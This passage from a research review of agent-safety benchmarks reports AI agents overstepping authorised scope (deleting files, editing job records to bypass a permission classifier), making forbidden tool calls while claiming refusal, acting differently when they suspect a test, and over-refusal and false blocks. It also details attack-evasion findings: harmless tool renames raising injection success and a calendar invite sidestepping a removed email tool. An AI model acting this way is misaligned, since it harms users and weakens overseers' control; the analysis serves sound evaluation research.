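However, some restrictions in the key do not appear in the requests. In the file-cleanup family, one request is to delete "my stale artifacts" for a range of tickets. The key permits deleting only files from the authentication component and forbids deleting a billing file with a matching ticket number, though the request mentions neither component. Removing "my" from the request does not change the permitted list. Many requests also include an instruction to act without asking a question if the workspace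 gives the agent enough information.

### The first result: 81% missed

Ji and colleagues ran the requests through Claude Code in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and Claude Opus then judged each one against the answer key.

| Task family | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
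| Job cancellation | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 | 53.1% |
| File cleanup | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 | 92.9% |
| Branch cleanup | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 77.3% |
| Service restart | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 75.0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). Ji and colleagues designed their requests to test unclear boundaries, so they caution against comparing the miss rate with the 17% that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions.

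Some of the misses come from auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. Ninety-three actions bypassed the classifier this way, and 51 of them were unsafe. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%).

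The labels also inflate the miss rate. In one file-cleanup run, the user names a single file to delete, and the agent uses a short script to remove only that entry from the storage index. The judge counts this as a miss because the agent didn't use the command-line tool. The benchmark's stated rule is that an action is safe if all its targets are permitted, so this one should have been labelled safe. In the job-cancellation family, by contrast, Ji and colleagues treat direct edits to the records of authorised jobs as correctly allowed. File cleanup accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that family the miss rate is 64% (37 of 58).

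This inconsistency may also explain why the miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, when the user explicitly named the target. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to catch bulk operations and miss precise ones, though they note that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend. A simpler explanation is that many of these actions reached the right target by a method the judge counted as unsafe.

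One human annotator checked 50 of the judge's labels and agreed with 44, or 88%. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa, the version for two labellers, of 0.82. With only two categories, safe and unsafe, 88% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.76, so the paper probably treated the four outcomes in the table as separate categories, even though the logs already showed whether auto mode had blocked each action. Three of the six disagreements concerned the question of method. Reversing all six labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

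### The re-examination of three products

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They labelled actions with a program instead of an LLM judge. Their program classed an action as out of scope if any of its targets was missing from the permitted list, whatever method the agent used.

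With these labels, Claude Code and Codex took out-of-scope actions on 0% of requests that named their target, and Qwen Code did so on 3%. This supports the suspicion that method rather than target caused many of the earlier misses on named targets, although the agents had also changed.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
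| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The counts differ because each checker judged its own agent's actions. On these requests, none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex, for example, blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without carrying them out, and changed one condition at a time. Using a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

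More information about the targets did not help either. Nine models judged the actions using the same procedure and together missed 58% of those that were out of scope. The miss rate was 62% when the models were also given tool outputs, and 59% when they were given the current owner and status of each target as well.

The checkers had difficulty mainly because they did not have the rules the labels were based on. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the restriction that the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. These restrictions concerned the component, the environment or the owner.

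Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request. One statement permits deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belong to the user alex and to the authentication component. The statements give conditions rather than a list of objects, so the checker still has to determine whether each target meets the conditions.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
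|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers judged the same actions again. Codex has a range because Yang and colleagues ran its comparison twice. The drop in false blocks is important, because a statement that merely made the checkers more cautious would have increased them. (For Codex, that drop falls just short of statistical significance.)

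Once the scope was explicit, information about the targets became useful. In the common procedure, scope statements cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, so a checker needs the earlier output to find out whose job it is. The agents also behaved better with scope statements, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns.

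Some of the remaining misses occur because Codex and the answer key use different criteria for blocking. Codex rates authorisation and risk separately. In one of its two runs with scope statements, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. The answer key is based only on authorisation, so these approvals count as errors even though Codex had identified the lack of authority.

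### Two readings of the unstated rules

On one reading, the labels depend on information that the checkers were not given. A request to delete "my stale artifacts" does not exclude billing files, so a checker that allows their deletion has followed the request as written. The original miss rates then mainly measure the difference between the requests and the answer key, and the rates with scope statements are a better measure of the checkers' judgement. But the rates with scope statements are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key and did not test partial or incorrect ones, which real users would sometimes write.

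On the opposite reading, a careful checker should stop when it is unclear whether the user has authorised an action. A request that doesn't mention colleagues' files doesn't give permission to delete them, and in a shared production environment a wrong deletion can do far more harm than stopping to ask. Qu and colleagues' definition of overeagerness also depends on what the user authorised rather than what she prohibited. The original miss rates remain relevant to someone who writes vague requests and expects the checker to protect other people's work.

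The second reading is more convincing for ownership than for components. Most people would assume they should leave a colleague's files alone, but they could not guess that a cleanup covers authentication files and not billing files. Showing the models who owned each target barely changed their overall miss rate, which suggests that they did not consistently apply even the assumption about ownership.

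A cautious checker would still do badly on AmPermBench because it would replace misses with false blocks. If it blocks deleting a billing file because the request leaves the component unclear, it has the same reason to block deleting an authentication file, but the answer key counts that second block as an error. Under the second reading, the right response is often to ask the user, but both studies label actions only as permitted or not. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, though they did not measure how often a system would have to ask or how much less convenient auto mode would become.

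## Turning agent runs into a rate

The log of an agent run contains the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Suppose an unauthorized user asks an agent for the records of patients in a drug trial. The agent queries the patient database, then writes that it can't share the data. This run counts as a refusal if the scorer checks only the messages, but as a violation if it checks the tool calls. Benchmarks use different rules for such cases, and for some models the choice of rule changes the score by tens of percentage points.

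### Words against actions

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in matched groups of three that present the same request as a plain chat message, as a task with tools available, and as a task with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the requests are harmful, which gives 384 harmful groups for each of the five open-weight models tested.

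An LLM judge decided whether each text reply was a refusal, and 20 fixed rules, one for each tool, scored the tool calls. A rule might fire when the agent asks for protected health data, leaves a required approval ticket blank, or sends material to an unapproved outside recipient. The rules also fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model, so false alarms can't explain most of the violations.

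The main measure is "conditioned divergence". If $R$ is the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, then

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests in } R \text{ whose tool-enabled version leads to an unsafe call}}{\text{all requests in } R}.$$

The table gives the results without jailbreak-style pressure. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat ($\Delta$) | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
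|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. A chat refusal hardly predicted what Qwen did with tools, whereas it roughly halved the chance of an unsafe call by Llama. Comparisons between models need some care because each model has its own set $R$. A model that refuses only 44% of the requests has probably refused the more blatant ones.

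The tool versions of the prompts also name particular tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't attribute the divergence to the presence of tools alone. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of tools by leaving AgentHarm's requests unchanged and varying only the instructions and tools around them. In all eight open-weight models tested, the refusal rate was 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools and an instruction to act than in chat.

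A system prompt encouraging tool use made little difference on its own. Showing the model the tool definitions reduced refusals in every case, even when the instructions still asked for a reply in words. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in chat, 40% to 55% with the tools visible, and 10% when told to use them. Part of the initial drop from 94% may come from a change in scoring, since an LLM judge scored the chat replies, while a program checked the other conditions for calls to the relevant tools.

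Words and actions can also conflict within a single run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on requests for protected data. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. These runs aren't always contradictory, because the scorer checks for a refusal only in the message after the last tool call. An agent may have opened the records, realised what they were and declined to pass them on, though it had still accessed them without authorisation.

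### Models that seldom call tools

Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls in the table, but Gupta and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign of good judgement. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low rate is partly due to calling tools less often in general.

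Cartagena and Teixeira make a similar argument about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under a neutral system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models made no forbidden call in only 11% to 24%. They conclude that Claude scored higher mainly because it avoided using tools.

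This conclusion is open to doubt, because making no call is the right response to a harmful request. Counting only runs with a call removes a model's successful refusals and keeps its failures. A model that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and carried out the other five would score zero on this measure. Tool use on benign requests better distinguishes caution from passivity, and it is the evidence that counts against Command R.

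DeepSeek V3.2 is a clearer case of a misleading improvement. A system prompt that urged it to use tools raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%. However, the model used tools less with this prompt, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with calls, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 14% to 22%.

A run with no tool call can still be harmful. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of the requests, but 67.2% of its answers were harmful because it usually answered from its own knowledge. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a call would have given a rate of 7.8%. Across the seven models, answers without a call added an average of 11.2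 percentage points to the harm rate. Counting these answers matters mainly when the harm lies in information, because a model that makes no call does no damage if the harmful act is, for example, a bank transfer.

### Runs with both a refusal and a harmful call

Agent Security Bench (ASB) counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, whatever the agent writes. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that 5% to 28% of the successes in its ASB runs included a refusal. It therefore reports a second rate, "committed" attack success, which counts a success only if the agent never refuses.

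On the original version of ASB, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate was 47.6% under the benchmark's own rule and 36.7% under the committed rule. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 23.0% and 20.9%. Switching from the benchmark's rule to the committed rule narrows the gap between the models from about 25 points to about 16.

The benchmark's own rule is the better guide to damage when the harness executes calls immediately, because a later refusal doesn't undo a call. The committed rule is better for finding out whether a model refused at any point in the run. It depends on detecting refusals, which Karamchandani and colleagues did with a fixed list of phrases.

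AgentHarm measures harmful task completion and refusal separately. Its main score is the average share of grading criteria that the agent met on the harmful tasks, and Wang and colleagues point out that the refusal flag doesn't affect this score. An LLM judge sets the flag after reading all the agent's messages, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had seen agents refuse after making several tool calls. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a refusal at any point marks the whole task as refused. The same task can therefore add to both an agent's harm score and its refusal rate.

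Separate averages for refusal and task completion don't show how often a model does both in the same run. If it refuses in 50% of runs and completes the harmful task in 40%, it could do both in anywhere from 0% to 40% of runs. At 0%, its refusals are reliable, while at 40%, it refuses in every run where it completes the harmful task.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) notes that refused benign tasks in AgentHarm score zero, so a low benign score can mean either over-refusal (refusing tasks that are permitted) or lack of skill. The paper compares this score with the average on tasks the agent did not refuse, and attributes much of the drop in the benign score under several defences to refusals. It also combines the two halves of AgentHarm into one number, the harmonic mean of the benign score and one minus the harm score. This number is zero both for an agent that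 refuses everything and for a harmless agent that can't complete any task.

### Output that the scorer can't read

Some runs end without a usable answer or a well-formed tool call. Wang and colleagues ran 22 models on 300 items from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark scored by fixed rules, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. The table shows how the share of attacks resisted changes under three ways of treating the invalid outputs.

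| Model | Valid outputs | Invalid outputs dropped | Invalid outputs counted as safe | Invalid outputs counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 | 59.8% | 74.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted 37 attacks and produced 184 invalid outputs. Depending on how the tester treats invalid outputs, it is either one of the least robust models or about as robust as Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-nano ranks above o3-mini if the tester drops invalid outputs and below it if the tester counts them as successful attacks.

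Dropping invalid outputs assumes that the model would have behaved the same way on those items as on the rest. It also removes more items from weaker models, since models with higher scores on general knowledge tests tended to produce more valid output (a rank correlation of 0.55). Counting invalid output as safe is accurate for that run, because a call that the harness can't read does nothing, but the model could turn out to be less safe if the developer fixed the formatting problem. Counting it as a successful attack gives a worst-case estimate.

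Software defaults can determine how runs are counted without the tester noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, keeps badly formatted answers and detected refusals in the denominator and by default gives both a score of zero. Zero is a failure on a test of correct answers, but the best possible result on a scale that measures harm.

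The choice matters less when few runs fail. In one comparison of two ASB versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to produce a usable plan in 4.1% of runs on one version and 5.9% on the other. Karamchandani and colleagues' estimates of the difference in attack success between the versions ranged only from 12.0 to 13.9 points under the same three rules.

### Checkers that give no verdict

A checker can also fail to answer, and the product then has to allow or block the call without a verdict. Claude Code blocks it. Its first stage allows calls that look safe and sends the rest to a second stage for a reasoned decision. When Yang and colleagues replaced its checker model, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the results appeared to improve because Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code blocked those calls.

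On 224 authorised actions taken from prompt-injection tasks, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%). If Claude Code had instead allowed calls when no verdict arrived, the same responses would have produced 24 misses out of 24 and no false blocks on the authorised actions. Neither pair of rates measures how well Opus 5.5 distinguishes authorised from out-of-scope actions at the second stage, because it gave no verdicts there.

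A block rate for the finished product should include such refusals, since the user experiences them as blocks. Anyone choosing a checker model needs to count them separately. The miss rate alone would have made Opus 5.5 look like a large improvement.

### The F1 score on R-Judge

Once every case has a verdict, the formula that summarises them can still hide how a system behaves. On R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores $2(0.527)/1.527 = 0.690$, while the five models that Wang and colleagues found below that baseline scored between 0.30 and 0.57. Writing F1 in terms of counts makes the reason clearer:

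$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe records caught, $FP$ the number of safe records wrongly flagged, and $FN$ the number of unsafe records missed. Safe records that the model correctly clears do not appear in the formula.

Two of the models have an F1 of about 0.70 but made opposite errors. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, while Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the unsafe records but cleared only 4% of the safe ones. (The shares caught are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.) Balanced accuracy separates the two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, which did little better than guessing.

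If 10% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would give an F1 score of 0.18, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe records.

### The choice of judge

Rules can check whether an email went to an attacker's address, but many benchmarks use an LLM judge to decide whether a reply is a refusal or how much harm it does. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the scorer matters for chat responses. They separated five benchmarks of harmful requests into their prompts and their scorers (the judge model, its instructions and its threshold). They then used every scorer on 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts. They generated each response once and gave the same response to every scorer, so differences between scorers did not come from the models answering differently.

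The most extreme scorer was the one from ForbiddenQuestions, which uses a small older model and counts almost any answer as unsafe. It flagged 97.4% of the responses to its own prompts. The other four scorers flagged about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses, and the lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details.

Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across sets of prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. The scorers disagreed most about borderline responses, such as a refusal followed by an explanation of the topic, or a general account of how a kind of misuse works.

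This problem affects tests of agents less when a judge only has to recognise refusals. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, two Claude models agreed on 97.4% of 538 replies. Grading harm seems to be harder. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as harmful, and it agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 400 outputs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first compares two models from the same company and the second compares a model with a person.

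Some benchmarks ask one judge for both decisions. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, asks the judge for a yes-or-no refusal label and then a harm score from 0 to 100. This saves a second call, but a mistaken refusal label could influence the harm score. If it does, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Grading severity instead of success

A yes-or-no attack success rate counts an unwanted note in the user's own files the same as a confidential document sent to a stranger. AgentHarm's partial credit measures how much of a task the agent completed, so it doesn't address this. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades each run by the worst action the agent took on the attacker's behalf. A program assigns one of seven levels by looking up each tool's effects and checking whether the call's arguments match the attacker's goal.

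The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's office tasks, with and without spotlighting, a defence that marks where untrusted text begins and ends. Each column covers 50 runs.

| Level | Worst action in the run | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| 1 | A harmful action that a control blocked | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A reversible action affecting only the user | 0 | 0 |
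| 3 | An irreversible action affecting only the user | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | New access or privileges for someone | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A series of harmful actions of increasing severity | 1 | 2 |
| | AgentDojo's attack success rate | 48% | 40% |

Without a defence, 35 of the 50 runs reached level 3 or higher, but AgentDojo counted only 24 as successful attacks, probably because it requires the attacker's whole goal to be achieved. Some attacks ask the agent to send information out and then delete the evidence, so if the agent sends the information but doesn't delete anything, the attack isn't counted as successful.

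Owiredu-Ashley emphasises that spotlighting lowered the attack success rate while the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. With so few runs, that increase could easily be chance. A result for another defence is more convincing because it rests on what happened in a particular run. Removing dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, cut GPT-4o mini's attack success rate from 40% to 0% over 55 runs. But in one of those runs, the agent reached the attacker by creating a calendar event with the attacker's address as a participant. AgentDojo recorded a successful defence because its check was for an email.

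To use the scale, someone has to write a table of tool effects for each new environment, since deleting a file is irreversible only where no backup exists. The program can recognise an attack only when the attacker's goal names a distinct target, such as an address or a file. The levels also don't account for what the agent disclosed, so a trivial message and a customer database sent to the same outside address would both be level 4.

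An LLM judge can apply the scale without the table of tool effects. Three judges from different companies read plain descriptions of 188 runs and matched the program's level in 86% to 97% of them. But all three missed the escalating chains and rated every level 6 run as level 4. They identified the email to an outsider but did not raise the level for the deletion that followed.

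## How tool names and prompt format change the score

Renaming the malicious tools in Agent Security Bench (ASB) so that they sound harmless raises the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points. For example, `DNSPoisoning`, named after an attack that sends visitors to the wrong website, becomes `DNSConfiguration` wherever the agent sees it. The harmful action, the simulated environment and the scoring rule stay the same, so a score that reflected only how well the agent resists the attack should hardly change.

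### Changing only what the agent sees

Karamchandani and colleagues measured this effect in 28,904 runs on three benchmarks. They divide a test case into six parts: the environment, the attacker's objective, the policy that defines a violation, the criterion for a successful attack, the mechanism that applies this criterion, and the information shown to the agent. They call a change "threat-preserving" if it alters only the information shown to the agent. For a benchmark $B$, a model $m$ and a change $T$, the effect on the score is

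$$\Delta_T(B,m) = \text{ASR}(T(B),m) - \text{ASR}(B,m).$$

A positive value means that more attacks succeed with the new wording.

The study changes tool names in three ways. A spelling change, such as `DNS_Poisoning`, tests whether trivial edits move the score. A neutral rewording, such as `fetch_file` for `read_file`, changes the words without adding a hint of danger. The third kind of change, such as `DNSConfiguration`, adds or removes threat words. Karamchandani and colleagues chose the new names without looking at how models responded to them, and checked that the scoring rules stayed identical. They did not require a new name to mean the same as the old one.

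### Results on the three benchmarks

The benchmarks deliver their attacks differently. ASB injects an instruction to use a separate malicious tool. Most of these tools have threatening names, so the researchers removed the threat words. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool with a harmless name, such as `stone`, and AgentDojo's injections are meant to make the agent misuse an ordinary tool. The researchers added threat words to these two benchmarks.

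| Benchmark and change | Model | Attack success, original names | Attack success, new names | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, threat words removed | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) |
| ASB, threat words removed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
| MCPTox, threat words added | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% | −11.00 (−15.60 to −6.57) |
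| MCPTox, threat words added | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% | −4.11 (−7.55 to −0.99) |
| AgentDojo, threat words added | GPT-4o mini | 22.74% | 22.24% | −0.50 (−3.65 to 2.51) |

The ASB figures are committed attack success rates, which don't count runs with a refusal as successes. Spelling changes moved them by less than two points, and so did rewriting the tools' descriptions without changing their names. No single tool explains the increase, which stayed between 9.9 and 14.4 points when each of the 36 tools was left out in turn.

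The new ASB names may also have changed what the tools appeared to do, since configuring DNS is a legitimate job. The researchers tried to write neutral names closer to the originals, but dropped that experiment after only ten of 30 candidates passed a blind check that they still described the same function. The ASB result therefore shows that names matter, but not whether the models reacted to the threat words or to the apparent function.

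On AgentDojo, attack success barely changed, but success on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool fell by 5.36 points, from 33.93% to 28.57%. The agent called the tool in 99.6% of runs under both names, so it was not avoiding the renamed tool. But success also rose by 5.24 points on tasks that did not use the tool, even though nothing those tasks depended on had changed. Drift in the model service could produce shifts of this size, and Karamchandani and colleagues treat the fall as only suggestive.

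### The matched-name control

The threatening names in MCPTox are longer than names like `stone`, have more parts and use different capitalisation. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a control to separate the effect of these features from that of the threat words. They gave each tool a harmless name that matched the threatening one in length, capitalisation and number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). They settled on the harmless names and the analysis before testing any model with those names.

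The threat words did not cause the whole drop in GPT-5-mini's attack success, because matched harmless names also lowered it, by 8.54 points compared with 11.00 for the threatening names. The difference of −2.46 points has a 95% interval from −5.58 to +0.66, so it could be zero. It is also close to the noise between repeated runs, since two versions with identical text gave changes of −0.99 and −3.12 points.

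Harmless names that did not match the form of the threatening ones lowered attack success by only two to three points. Some feature of a name's form therefore seems to affect GPT-5-mini's score, though the study does not identify which. For Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless names that did match changed the score by only 0.16 points, and the threatening names lowered it by a further 3.94. That further drop is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the score could not have fallen far because it started at 9%.

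### Is it a fault to react to names?

Tool names carry information, so an agent has good reason to be more wary of `DNSPoisoning` than of `DNSConfiguration`. An agent that ignored names would also choose tools badly in ordinary work. Karamchandani and colleagues accept that some change in behaviour is reasonable, so they do not expect $\Delta_T$ to be zero. They ask whether a conclusion drawn from one set of names holds for another.

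This is a good defence of the models' behaviour on ASB, but not of the score. An attacker in ASB's scenario can easily pick a harmless name, so results with the original names understate by about 12 to 13 points what such an attacker could achieve. Karamchandani and colleagues recommend also reporting the highest attack success rate across the versions tested when an attacker controls the wording. If the benchmark's designer controls it, the change in score between versions shows how much the score depends on the designer's choices.

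The defence works less well for GPT-5-mini on MCPTox, where most of the drop also occurred with harmless names. The length and capitalisation of a name are weak evidence of whether a tool is dangerous.

Some designers avoid threatening tool names from the start. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models the same 21 generic tools. The tool `process_candidate`, for example, can filter job applicants by qualifications or, improperly, by gender. If it were called `discriminate_candidates`, a model could refuse because of the name alone, and tools in real applications usually have neutral names.

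Even when tool names are neutral, the rest of the prompt can change the result. When Bonás and colleagues replaced a system prompt that told models to refuse unethical requests with one that did not, the rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64%. That swap removed an instruction, whereas translating a request is closer to rewording it. With the prompt that told models to refuse, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions on 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones. This was an extreme case, but 14 of the 30 models did worse in Hindi than in English and only four did better. A language model translated the requests from Portuguese without systematic human review, so translation errors may explain part of the gap.

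### The format of tool specifications

Models refuse less often when they can see the tools' specifications, which are usually written in JSON, a structured data format. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Tool Specifications Matter* whether the specifications' content or their format causes this.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% with a full agent prompt. The researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal activations. The average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction", and a request's position along it indicates how strongly the model tends towards refusing. The table shows how well this position separates the two kinds of request, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better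 than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With agent role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool specifications as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Usual format, nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Rewriting the specifications as plain text restored much of the separation, but keeping the format and replacing the meaningful words with nonsense had little effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training leads models to associate the structured format with taking action, which may weaken refusal.

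A weaker internal signal need not change behaviour, so a safety check built by Pan and colleagues gives more useful evidence about refusal rates. The model first judges whether a request is safe, and it can use a tool only if it answers yes. They compared a version of this check that used the usual specifications with one that used plain text. On AgentHarm, the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models was 45.0% with the usual specifications and 70.6% with plain text. The published accuracy figures imply that the models handled about 85% of benign requests correctly with the usual specifications and 89% with plain text, so the increase in refusals did not extend to benign requests.

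The average hides large differences between models, and not every model refuses less often with the structured format. Llama's refusal rate rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 66.4% to 57.4%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that when tools were present, they could still read the harmfulness of a request from the activations of open-weight models, but it took a stronger signal of harm to trigger a refusal. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' result, because a model's activations can encode that a request is harmful without causing a refusal.

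### Multiple-choice and open answers

Format also matters in safety tests that involve no tool calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias, 5.7 higher on one of truthfulness, and 19.6 higher on one of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so the open-ended format isn't simply easier.

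Gringras's gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points reflect changes in both the models' answers and the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open ones. Karamchandani and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, which makes the shifts they report easier to interpret. We also can't assume that agents' refusal rates would change by as much as Gringras's scores did.

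His main experiment applies more directly to testing agents because it shows that a harness can change the format of a task without the tester noticing. One harness split each question into parts and sent them to separate model calls, usually without the answer options, and safety scores fell by 7.3 points on average. Two harnesses that kept the question whole lowered the average by only 0.8 points each. When Gringras restored the options for a subset of questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered none.

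### Recognition of a test

A tool called `DNSPoisoning` might reveal to a model that it is being tested, since few real companies would offer such a tool. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, their scores may not predict what they do in ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

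Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 records as tests or real conversations. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that can make this distinction when asked may still not consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task.

Some of models' apparent ability to tell tests from real requests is a reaction to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a set of prompts in which tests and real requests each appeared in both benchmark and casual style. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC on this set was 0.491, no better than guessing, compared with 0.644 on ordinary conversations.

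Evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and prompt more caution. In another episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response to a simulated evaluation might be to refuse, but it decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

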